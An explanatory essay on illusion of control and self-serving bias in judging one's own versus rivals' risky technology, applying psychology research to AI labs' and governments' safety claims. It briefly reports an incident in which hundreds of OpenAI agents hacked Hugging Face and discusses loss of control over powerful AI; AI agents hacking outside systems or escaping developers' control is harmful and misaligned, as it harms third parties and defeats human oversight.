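# Illusion of control and self-serving bias in judging one's own and others' risky technology

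## The claim to be judged: our technology is safe, theirs is dangerous

People who own or build something dangerous often trust it more in their own hands than in anyone else's. Drivers do this with cars, and governments have done it with nuclear weapons. Psychologists have studied this habit mostly in individuals. They call it the illusion of control when people overestimate their influence over an outcome, and self-serving bias when people credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures. But the judgement isn't always biased, because some drivers are safer than others, and the same may be true of companies and states. Anyone judging the claim "ours is safe, theirs is dangerous" therefore has to work out how much of it the facts support.

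The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI are a current example. Zarkesh (2026), who spent nearly two years as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that much of the company's justification for pushing AI forward is that it does not trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh wrote that it is most pessimistic about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In November, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reported that Altman could not vouch for Anthropic's approach. Twelve days later, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

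The two positions are only roughly symmetrical. Altman voiced a doubt, which is weaker than claiming that OpenAI is the safer company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some employees at both companies fear their own technology is unsafe. These employees can still believe that the technology is safer with their company than with a competitor. This comparative claim is harder to refute than a claim that their technology is safe, because someone can hold it even if they think their own product is very dangerous.

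### The biases and how they differ

The own-other gap is the risk a person assigns to another's technology minus the risk they assign to their own. Someone who gives a rival's system a 30% chance of a serious accident and their own a 10% chance has a gap of 20 percentage points. With AI, the risk is the chance of harm to anyone, since an accident at one laboratory could hurt people who have never heard of it.

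Several psychological terms bear on such a gap, and they are easy to confuse. A driver in winter can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | How far a person believes their own actions can prevent or limit a harm | She thinks careful braking prevents most skids |
| Illusion of control | Believing one has more influence over an outcome than one has | She thinks her braking will work on sheet ice, where nobody's does |
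| Optimism bias | Judging harm to oneself less likely than the facts warrant | She puts her chance of a crash this year at 1% when the facts warrant 4% |
| Comparative optimism | Judging one's own risk lower than that of comparable others, whether or not this is mistaken | She thinks she is less likely to crash than her neighbours |
| Better-than-average effect | Rating one's own skills or traits above those of the average peer | She thinks she handles a car better than most people |
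| Self-serving bias | Crediting one's successes to oneself and blaming one's failures on circumstances | A safe winter proves her skill; a skid was the ice |
| Actor-observer asymmetry | The claim that people explain their own acts by the situation and others' acts by character | She skidded because of the ice; the man behind her skidded because he is reckless |

Optimism bias is an error about how likely an outcome is, while the illusion of control is an error about how much one can influence it. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A hiker may think lightning will never strike him without thinking he can control it. And our driver may overestimate both how well she can brake and how dangerous the ice is, and so judge her chance of a crash roughly correctly.

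Self-serving bias and actor-observer asymmetry both describe how people explain events afterward, but they differ on successes. After a safe winter, a driver with a self-serving bias credits her own skill. Actor-observer asymmetry applies to both good and bad outcomes, so it predicts that she will credit the dry roads. After a skid, both predict that she will blame the road, so the excuse alone cannot show which of the two explains it.

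Some of these terms do not imply a mistake. If the driver covers 2,000 miles a year and her neighbours cover 10,000, her comparative optimism is probably correct. Similarly, if she blames ice for an accident, the explanation may be both convenient and true. So a study that finds people rate their own risk below other people's does not by itself show whether they are biased.

### Splitting the gap into four parts

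Any own-other gap is the sum of four quantities:

**own-other gap = real difference in safety + difference in information + error about oneself + error about the other**

Making this exact takes three figures for each technology. The true risk is what someone with all the relevant facts would say. The supported risk is what an unbiased reader would conclude from the evidence the judge actually has. The judged risk is the figure the judge gives. Then:

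- The real difference in safety is the other's true risk minus one's own true risk.
- The difference in information is the amount by which the other's supported risk exceeds its true risk, minus the same amount for oneself.
- The error about oneself is one's own supported risk minus one's own judged risk.
- The error about the other is the other's judged risk minus the other's supported risk.

The true and supported figures cancel in the sum of the four, leaving the gap, which is the judged risk of the other's technology minus the judged risk of one's own.

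Only the two error terms are bias. The information term covers honest mistakes, in which someone reads thin or misleading evidence fairly but reaches the wrong estimate. For example, Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton thinks this is partly luck. If so, an employee could read Anthropic's record fairly and still underestimate the company's risk. An employee who knew about the luck and ignored it would be making an error about oneself.

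In a hypothetical case, the staff of Laboratory A estimate the chance of a serious accident within ten years at 10% for their own laboratory and 30% for Laboratory B. At least three different situations could produce this 20-point gap.

| | Warranted | Mistaken | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, A and B | 10% and 30% | 20% and 20% | 10% and 10% |
| Supported risk, A and B | 10% and 30% | 20% and 20% | 10% and 30% |
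| Judged risk, A and B | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% |
| Real difference in safety | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in information | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Error about oneself | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Error about the other | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Own-other gap | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the first world, B is three times as dangerous as A, and A's staff estimate both risks correctly. In the second, the laboratories are equally dangerous and A's staff have enough evidence to know it, but they rate their own risk ten points too low and B's ten points too high. In the third, B is as careful as A but keeps its safeguards secret, so A's staff judge it by the industry's bad record and overestimate its risk without being biased.

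A's staff would say the same thing in all three worlds, but the last two would differ if B opened its files. The uninformed gap would close, because it rested on ignorance, while the mistaken gap would remain, because A's staff had already failed to follow evidence that pointed to equal risk.

Real cases will be mixtures, and any of the four terms can be negative. Suppose the true difference is 5 points and bias adds 15. A's staff would be right that B is more dangerous, but they would see a gap of 20 points, four times the true one. That error matters a good deal if they mean to use the gap to justify something with serious downsides.

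### Why mirrored claims prove less than they seem to

Suppose the staff of laboratory A say they are safer than laboratory B, and B's staff say the reverse. At least one group is wrong, and both are wrong if the laboratories are equally safe. The disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. It also doesn't justify concluding that both groups are flattering themselves and the laboratories are equally safe, without checking whether one is actually safer.

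The claims are weak evidence, because each side would probably make its claim whether or not it was true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safer of two laboratories calls itself the safer one 95% of the time, and the more dangerous one does so 90% of the time. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that A is safer should raise that to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, after hearing A's claim. B's matching claim then brings it back to 50%.

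Admissions of fault are stronger evidence, since a self-flattering speaker is less likely to make them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Hugging Face incident gave him an easy chance to blame a competitor, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure, and that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He was arguing for industry-wide limits, so the admission also served his case. Still, it counts against the idea that Anthropic's leadership can see only its rivals' faults.

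Two rivals can each call the other dangerous and both be right, but they cannot both be right in claiming to be the safer of the two. In a 1983 essay reprinted in Coleman and Deutsch (2015), *Morton Deutsch*, the psychologist Morton Deutsch wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union were each correct to think the other hostile and dangerous to peace.

The speakers may also have different harms in mind. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described "competing theories of danger" among AI leaders. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that a few gatekeepers will control the technology, while Amodei and his allies fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. If one side calls openly available models safer and the other calls closed ones safer, each may be right about the harm it worries about, so no one can say who is wrong without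 specifying the harm.

During the Cold War, Baroch (1982) also urged American diplomats entering arms talks to understand the Soviet Union better and to avoid what the Heritage Foundation's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* warned against, broadly the assumption that an adversary is much like oneself. Even without sharing his view of the Soviet Union, one can accept that two rivals would make matching accusations whether they were equally dangerous or one was far worse.

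### Why AI raises the question

In AI, people use the own-other gap to justify staying ahead of rivals. They usually argue that someone is going to build very powerful AI, and that a reckless rival would build it dangerously while they would build it carefully. The argument depends on this difference in safety, but whether staying ahead lowers the total risk has to be worked out separately.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts much of this. He holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that safe AI is possible, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the risk depends on what the builders do: how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he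 is right, laboratories that behave differently should differ in safety, and the real difference could be large.

But on the same view, the outcome depends on how much influence the builders actually have, which an illusion of control would lead them to overestimate. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, and disagrees. Lifland expects that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

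Zarkesh argues that the more charitably Anthropic's staff come to see their competitors, the harder it becomes for them to justify their own acceleration on safety grounds. That gives them a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, whatever OpenAI does, which makes the error about the other, described above, more likely. Zarkesh admits to motivated reasoning (reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants) and recognised its extent only after leaving.

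This testimony comes from one person who left partly out of disagreement, but who also praises Anthropic a good deal, including for delaying a major training run. Having a motive to believe something also doesn't make the belief false. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

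Governments reason similarly. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), President Trump has resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. Chen (2026) presents the Chinese version in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoting experts who said that the American fixation on China was pushing safety aside, while China was advancing the technology and its governance together.

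In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks the American side why it assumes that the country that builds AI will still control it if the AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The question applies equally to the Chinese side. Good intentions offer little protection against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop.

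### The order of the checks

A reader faced with such a claim can take the four parts of the gap in a practical order:

1. Measure the gap, using the same harm and the same period for both technologies.
2. See whether felt control produces it, by asking whether people lower their estimates when they feel in charge and nothing else has changed.
3. See whether the control is real. An operator who can reliably stop a failing system has earned a lower estimate.
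4. Compare how each side explains its own accidents with how it explains the other's.

Most of the experiments behind these checks tested individuals, often students or drivers. We therefore need to establish how far their results apply to organisations and states before applying the checks to AI developers and countries. The estimate then has to be corrected for any bias found before anyone acts on it.

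## Measuring the gap between own risk and others' risk

For more than forty years psychologists have asked people how likely they are to fall ill, divorce or crash a car, and how likely other people are. Most people rate their own risk as lower. Many researchers call this "unrealistic optimism" or "the optimistic bias", but in *The Effect of Target Group Size on Risk Judgments and Comparative Optimism*, Price, Smith and Lench (2006) preferred the term "comparative optimism" because researchers usually don't measure a participant's actual risk. Their caution was sensible because people with no bias could have produced some of the field's best-known results.

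### One question or two

Researchers measure comparative optimism in two ways. In the direct method, they ask people a single question, such as how likely they are to have a heart attack compared with others of their age and sex. People typically answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), where 0 means as likely as the average person. In the indirect method, researchers ask people to estimate their own chance of a heart attack and the average person's, then subtract the first estimate from the second to get the own-other gap.

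Researchers then average the answers across the group. One person may well be at lower risk than average, but a whole population can't be. If people on average rate their own risk as below average, some of them seem to be mistaken, though researchers can't tell which ones.

The direct question is quicker and easier to understand. It also tends to produce a larger gap, though not in every study (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001, *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*). But a single answer mixes two beliefs. Someone who circles −2 may think she is unusually safe or that other people are unusually reckless, and the researcher can't tell which.

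Which harms produce the biggest gap can depend on the method. Price, Pentecost and Voth (2002), in *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias*, found that the gap grew as events became rarer when people compared their own risk with others' directly, but grew as events became more common when they estimated the two risks separately. The reason is probably partly arithmetic. Someone who puts her own risk at 1% and other people's at 2% has a gap of only one percentage point, but she thinks she is half as likely to come to harm, and on a direct scale she might well circle −2. For rare catastrophes, the ratio of the two estimates is therefore worth looking at as well as the difference.

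### What people say about themselves

Weinstein's (1980) *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* made the comparison method standard. In the first of two studies, 258 college students estimated how much their own chances of experiencing each of 42 events differed from their classmates'. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones.

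In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to rank either their safety or their skill as drivers against the other participants. Half of the Americans who rated their safety put themselves among the safest 20%. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. The researchers registered their methods in advance and tried several response scales.

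| Who answered | Rated themselves safer than the median driver | Rated themselves more skilled than the median driver |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, Sweden | 77% | 69% |
| Svenson, United States | 88% | 93% |
| Koppel and colleagues, original scale | 93% | 91% |
| Koppel and colleagues, scale with a 50% option | 91% | 78% |

The original scale had no option for exactly average. When Koppel and colleagues added one, about 15% of those rating their skill chose it, and the share who placed themselves above the median fell to 78%. Some of the original majority may have meant "about average".

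Most drivers can be safer than average if "average" means the mean, although people often describe such results as mathematically impossible. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the mean is one accident each, and nine of the ten are safer than average. Elvik (2013), in *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?*, found a similar pattern in real accident records. In the data sets Elvik describes, about 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the average driver, so a large majority could correctly say that they are. This doesn't justify the answers in the table, because those drivers gave their rank, and only half of all drivers can be in the safer half.

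The broadest evidence comes from *The better-than-average effect in comparative self-evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2020), which combined 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants. The average effect (dz) was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). dz is the mean difference between people's ratings of themselves and of the average peer, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above the average peer. The effect was larger with the direct method, and larger for European Americans than for East Asians.

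These figures concern traits and abilities, so they are better evidence about claims like "we are more careful than they are" than about estimates of accident risk. Zell and colleagues also found a larger effect for personality traits than for abilities, so a claim to be more responsible than a rival may deserve more suspicion than a claim to be more competent.

Most older studies asked people about harm to themselves, but a dangerous technology mostly threatens others. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* is a closer parallel because it also measured how people judged their risk of infecting others. It found comparative optimism about both infecting others and catching the virus, and the result held over time and in new samples. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, with about 8,700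 participants, found a large effect for catching the virus (d = 0.80) and a smaller one for how severe the illness would be (d = 0.35). Participants thought they had much less control over severity than over infection.

### Which of the two estimates moves

The gap can widen because people lower their estimate of their own risk or because they raise their estimate of everyone else's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reviewed the research to find out which happens under various conditions. Answering this required studies that reported the two estimates separately, and there were few.

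| What changes | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for others | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People feel less control over the harm | Higher | Higher in some samples | 3 |
| They have experienced the harm | Higher | No change | 2 |
| They are about to learn the outcome | Higher | No change | 2 |
| They are in a happy mood | No change | Higher | 2 |
| They compare themselves with someone more distant | No change | Higher in three studies | 4 |

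One study examined the effect of experience after an earthquake in California. Students near the epicentre who were asked three days afterward thought they were as likely as anyone else to be seriously hurt in a natural disaster. A second group, asked three months later, thought they were safer than others. The two groups differed only in their estimates for themselves, so the earthquake seems to have made people less confident about their own safety without changing how they judged other people's.

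The evidence on control is a little less consistent. In one sample of 147 gay men judging the risk of HIV, those who felt less control gave higher risk estimates, and the link was about as strong for others' risk (a correlation of −0.29) as for their own (−0.28). In the other samples, the link was stronger for people's own risk. These results are all correlational, and when Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wrote, no published experiment had varied people's sense of control and measured both estimates. They therefore could not say whether feeling in control causes lower estimates.

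People gave roughly the same estimate of their own risk whoever they were compared with, but they rated a distant or vague target as being at greater risk than a close friend. One explanation is that a vague target such as "the average student" lets people picture someone especially reckless. Price and colleagues showed students photographs of one, five, ten or fifteen people and asked about the risk to the average member of the group. The larger the group, the higher the students rated that risk. A company that compares itself with "the industry" may therefore report a larger gap than if it named one competitor.

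Helweg-Larsen also asked American and Danish students about unplanned pregnancy, HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. On average, the Americans put their own risk at 12.6% and the average student's at 47.0%. The Danes gave 6.0% and 13.6%. The Americans' gap was more than four times as large, at about 34 points compared with 8, because they rated other students' risk much higher, even though birth control use was the same in the two samples. They also rated their own risk higher than the Danes did, so the larger gap doesn't mean they felt safer.

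### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) reused Weinstein's title, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, for a paper criticizing his method. They showed that people who make no errors can give answers that researchers would interpret as optimism.

Take a harm that strikes 5 people in every 100, and suppose that everyone knows the future. The average risk is 5%. The 95 people who will escape know that their own risk is zero, so they correctly rate themselves below average, and let's say they circle −1. The 5 who will be hit circle +3, the highest answer available. The group's average answer is:

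**(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.80**

This group is optimistic by the usual test, even though every answer in it is correct. For the answers to average zero, each of the five unlucky people would have to circle +19, but the scale stops at +3. Harris and Hahn call this scale attenuation.

Asking for two percentages fixes this particular problem. The 95 lucky people say 0% for themselves and 5% for the average person, a gap of 5 points each. The 5 unlucky people say 100% and 5%, a gap of −95 points each. The gaps add up to 95 × 5 − 5 × 95 = 0.

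But the sample also has to include enough unlucky people. A random sample of 100 will contain fewer than five of them about 44% of the time and more than five about 38% of the time. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, in which case everyone correctly reports a gap of 5 points. When people answer in percentages, these errors cancel over many samples, so they explain the result of one small study better than a result that keeps recurring.

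Harris and Hahn's remaining mechanism, base rate regression, doesn't require anyone to know the future. People tend to overestimate rare risks, partly because a guess about a 5% risk has much more room to be too high than too low. Suppose everyone thinks a harm strikes 10% of people when it really strikes 5%, and 80% of those it will strike have some warning sign, such as a family history, compared with 20% of the rest. People who update correctly using Bayes' theorem will put their own risk at about 31% if they have the sign and 3% if they don't. Since only 23% of people have it, the average estimate for oneself is 9.2%. That is below the 10% they assign to the average person, so they look optimistic, even though on average they overestimate their own risk. But the gap here is less than one percentage point, and such errors would have to be much larger to produce a gap like the American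 students'.

If these mechanisms, rather than wishful thinking, explain the bias, people should also rate themselves less likely than average to enjoy rare good events. Kruger and Burrus (2004) found this in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, and suggested that people think about their own chances and forget that a rare event is unlikely for everyone else too.

In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction again by asking 102 female undergraduates to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events on a scale from −5 to +5. The students rated their chances as below average for bad events (−0.32) and also for good ones (−0.46), many of which the researchers had chosen because they were rare. Students' estimates of how common each event was explained 58% of the variation between events, and how much they wanted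 it to happen explained no further variation.

Benoît and Dubra (2011) raised a separate problem with rankings in *Apparent Overconfidence*, arguing that a majority of perfectly rational people can rank themselves above average on an easy task. In a hypothetical population, half of all drivers have a 10% chance of an accident over ten years and the other half have a 50% chance, but nobody knows which half they belong to. After ten years, 70 of every 100 drivers have had no accident, and 45 of those 70 come from the safer half. Each of the 70 should therefore be 64% confident that they are safer than the median driver. As a result, 70% of drivers rationally place themselves in the top half.

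Even so, if people are unbiased, the probabilities they assign to being among the safest 30% of drivers must average 30%. At most 60% of them can then think they have at least an even chance of being in that group, since 60% of 50% is 30%. On the original scale, 71% of Koppel and colleagues' drivers placed themselves in the safest 30%, and 61% in the most skilled 30%.

If people choose a rank they think they have at least an even chance of reaching, then the safety ratings are higher than an unbiased population could give, while the skill ratings are about as high as one could give. This is some evidence of real bias about safety, but it isn't conclusive, because the participants were paid online workers with an average age of 40 and may have been safer than other drivers in their states.

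### Replies, and comparisons with what happened

Shepperd, Klein, Weinstein and colleagues responded to the statistical objection in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They distinguished optimism bias, which they call absolute optimism, from unrealistic comparative optimism. Researchers can look for either in an individual or a group, which makes four types, and the criticisms mainly affect comparative optimism in groups.

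This is correct but limited. If a smoker predicts a 2% chance of lung cancer and good medical data put it at 15%, a problem with the response scale can't explain the difference. Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that most research on optimism is of the type they criticised. They think the evidence for the other types is also overstated.

They also ran four experiments to see whether any bias remained once everyone had the same evidence. In one, students looked at a grid of hospital beds, some of them infected with a dangerous virus. Half estimated the chance that they would get an infected bed, and half estimated the chance that a student called Sarah would. In others, participants could lose £5 of real money. People did not give reliably lower estimates for themselves in any of the experiments, and in one of those with money they gave higher ones.

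Simply wanting to be safe doesn't seem to make people think they are. But these were situations of pure chance, where people had little control over the outcome. Harris and colleagues also note that their participants didn't have to gather any information, a step where bias could enter in real life. A company judging its own technology, by contrast, gathers the evidence itself and believes that its precautions affect the result.

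Studies that measured performance have also found evidence against the purely rational account. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore gave people easy quizzes and found that they ranked themselves higher than a rational group with a good understanding of the quizzes could have done. The result is more persuasive because two of these researchers had written the original objection. *Overconfidence Signals*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which 1,016 people judged their relative performance on two cognitive tests, and their answers didn't fit the rational account either. However, these studies tested how people judge their scores, and the results may not apply to how they judge their risk of an accident.

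For risks, the few studies that compared estimates with outcomes suggest that the gap comes more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own, according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd. Of the four parts of the gap, error about the other, or poor information about the other, is therefore a more likely explanation than error about oneself. A company could then judge its own technology fairly accurately and still be badly wrong about how much safer it is than a competitor's.

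One exception is a study in which some female Marines listed every time they had had sex and what contraception they had used, then estimated their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Their estimates were lower than those of Marines who had not made the list, and too low compared with the pregnancy rate of similar Marines. The researchers thought the women had focused on the precautions they took. If so, asking people to review their own safety record could make them more complacent, at least if they mostly remember the precautions.

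People may also give figures they don't believe. Simmons and Massey (2012) point out that when people can influence an outcome, such as when a project will finish, they may forecast optimistically to motivate themselves. An organisation could likewise announce an optimistic safety estimate to motivate its own staff.

### What to ask for before calling a gap a bias

The most important evidence is a measured outcome, because survey data alone can't show whether someone's low estimate of their own risk is a mistake or accurately reflects good precautions. For rare catastrophes, there may be no outcomes yet, and the best substitute is the record of smaller accidents. That record can show that an estimate is implausible, but seldom by how much.

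The comparison also needs a specific target. People who call their firm "safer than the rest of the industry" can be imagining the most careless firm in it, and if a few firms cause most of the accidents, nearly all the others can truthfully make the same claim. Naming another company, a kind of accident, and a period such as the next ten years makes the claim specific enough to be proved false.

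Finally, a study should collect separate estimates of each side's risk, so that an outsider can check each one against the evidence and see where any error lies. A poll that asks people to rate their own country's AI and a rival's can supply a specific target and separate estimates, but without a measured outcome it can't show that respondents are biased.

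## Checking whether a feeling of control is lowering the estimate

To test whether a feeling of control makes people rate their own technology as safer than a rival's, researchers have to change how much control people feel while keeping the danger the same. Few have done this. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different hazards or different people, and the most useful experiments ask people to imagine being either a car's driver or its passenger.

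### Voluntary risks and controllable ones

The research began with *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), in which Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger society will accept. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial and error, so past death rates would show what people accept. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station, which could serve as a standard for nuclear power. He also compared voluntary activities such as skiing with involuntary exposures such as living with electric power, and concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk when it is voluntary.

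But accepting a risk is different from thinking it small. A skier may know how dangerous skiing is and go anyway. Past death rates can also reflect people not knowing about a risk or having no say in it, and Starr noted that authorities and dogma influence which involuntary risks the public accepts.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants also rated nine characteristics of each risk, including how voluntary it was and how well a person could avoid death or serious injury through skill or diligence.

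If people think controllable hazards are safer, they should give lower risk ratings to hazards they rate as more controllable. But the two ratings were almost unrelated. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study and reported the original correlations. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.04 with controllability, 0.08 with voluntariness and 0.64 with dread, a gut-level fear of the hazard. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Starr may therefore have mistaken a dislike of dreaded hazards for a dislike of involuntary ones.

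He may also have mistaken the effect of control for the effect of choice. In the repeat study, which surveyed 75 Americans in 2013, the hazards that people rated as more voluntary were mostly rated as more controllable too (a correlation of 0.80). People usually choose to ski and can also ski carefully, while someone living near a nuclear plant may not have chosen it and may have no way to run it more safely. Comparing skiing with nuclear power therefore can't show whether choice or control matters.

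Comparing cars with airliners separates control from voluntariness a little better. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated the two about equally voluntary but gave cars a much higher score for control (4.4 out of 7, against 2.7). They also rated cars as riskier (50, against 34, on a scale where the least risky item on each person's list scored 10). The risk question was about deaths in society as a whole, and cars kill far more people than airliners do, so this result may not contradict the idea that control makes things feel safe.

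The main weakness of hazard ratings for judging an own-other gap is that they compare cars with planes. A person who trusts only her own driving is comparing the same kind of car with different drivers.

### Driver or passenger

*It Won't Happen to Me* (McKenna, 1993) made a comparison much closer to this one. It asked people how likely they were to be in a car accident as a driver, compared with other drivers, and as a passenger, compared with other passengers. According to *The Relationship Between Optimism and Perceived Control of Life Events* (Callisto, 2019), people thought they were much safer than others when driving, but as passengers they saw no difference between their own chances and anyone else's. Someone who is optimistic about everything should expect to be safer than average in both seats.

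McKenna also compared accidents that drivers can usually prevent, such as those on a sharp bend, with accidents they mostly can't, such as those after a tyre blowout. People were more optimistic about the preventable kind. He concluded that the bias depends on an illusion of control and that people have no general belief in their own luck.

Callisto reports an objection to this. A driver knows her own intentions and actions but little about other drivers'. For example, she knows she means to slow down in the rain, but she can't see that the man in the next lane means to do the same. This difference in knowledge would also explain the result for passengers, since a passenger has no special knowledge of how carefully she will be driven.

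If the objection is right, part of the gap comes from a difference in information. Part of it could still be bias, because people could work out that nearly everyone intends to drive carefully. A driver who counts only her own good intentions misjudges other drivers.

People may also think accidents are more common or more serious in one seat than in the other. For this reason, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd excluded studies that compare different events from their review of control.

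Doğan (2006), in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relation to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, found that 307 Turkish drivers judged risk differently when they imagined driving than when they imagined being driven. Doğan took this as evidence of an illusion of control, but the difference alone can't establish one, because a good driver really is safer driving than riding with an average driver. DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, similarly concluded that optimism arises because people persistently overestimate their control. He may well be right, but to show it a researcher has to know how much control people actually have.

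In *The Effect of Perceived Control on Risk Taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed people video of traffic and told half of them to imagine that they were driving and the other half that they were passengers. The people who imagined driving chose faster speeds. Everyone responded to the same kind of footage, so differences between the roads can't explain the result.

This is the best evidence that a feeling of control changes behaviour, but it is fairly narrow. The groups did not differ on the other measures of risk taking, and when several measures are tested, one may differ by chance. The researchers also measured the speed people chose, not the accident risk they perceived. People might prefer to be driven slowly because sudden movements are more unpleasant when someone else causes them.

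If the effect is real, feeling in control can raise a person's risk while lowering her estimate of it. For example, a driver who feels in control might do 35 miles an hour where she would otherwise want to do 30. Her car would then have 36% more energy to lose in a crash, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

### How strong the link is, and which way it runs

In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control over future events showed more comparative optimism. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that an earlier version of the analysis, covering 21 studies, found a correlation of 0.49, which is large for psychology. Squaring it gives 0.24, so perceived control was associated with about a quarter of the variation in optimism.

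The strength of the link depended on the participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they belonged to a high-risk group, and how the researchers measured optimism. Applying the figure of 0.49 to engineers or government officials would therefore be unwise.

A correlation also doesn't show which belief came first. Someone who has driven for twenty years without a crash may decide that her risk is low and then conclude that her driving is the reason. Or a third factor, such as careful driving, could produce both beliefs. A careful driver has more control than a careless one and is less likely to crash, so she could correctly report both high control and low risk.

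One small study helps a little with the problem of reverse causation, because it measured a general belief in control instead of asking about particular dangers. A low estimate of heart attack risk seems less likely to give a teenager a general belief in control than a belief that heart attacks are controllable. Among 84 Dutch high school students, those who believed less in their own control over life gave higher estimates of their own risk of harms such as heart attacks and drinking problems (correlation −0.33). Their estimates of other people's risk were almost unrelated to this belief (0.05). But teenagers who believe in control may also look after themselves better, which would lower their actual risk.

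Research on COVID-19 shows how easily the effect of control can be overestimated. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, participants were more optimistic about infection than about severity, and they also saw a very large difference in how much control they had over the two (d = 1.76). Participants who saw a larger difference in control tended to show a larger difference in optimism, but this relationship accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Most of the difference in optimism must have had other causes, unless the measure of control was poor.

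In *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, people were most optimistic about not infecting others, less so about not catching the virus, and least so about avoiding severe symptoms. The researchers suggested control as one explanation, since severity depended largely on a person's biology and there was no known cure. People may also have been reluctant to admit that they could infect someone.

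A feeling of control might also lower people's estimates of everyone's risk. Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022), in *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, surveyed 1,145 Americans in March 2020. Those with a stronger general sense of control were more likely to think they had a lower risk of infection than others of their age and gender. They were also less likely to think the virus was a serious danger to the population. Both relationships were weak, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.043 even in a sample this large.

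If the pattern is real, comparing people's risk estimates for their own technology with their estimates for others' would miss part of the effect. An engineer who feels in control might decide that the whole industry's risks are manageable. Her estimates for her own system and her competitors' would then be similar, even if both were far too low.

In four studies, Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) found that how much control people perceived over an outcome determined whether they judged their own prospects to be better or worse than other people's. A general wish to feel superior would not easily explain this, since it should make people rate themselves above others whether or not they feel in control.

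### Choosing a risk and controlling it

*Unpacking Perceived Control in Risk Perception* (Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2007) separates volition, which is whether a person chooses to expose herself to a risk, from control, which is whether she can influence what happens once she is exposed. Researchers often combine the two. A soldier ordered to drive a truck did not choose the risk but can affect it by how he drives, while a tourist who books a flight chose the risk but has no influence over how the plane is flown.

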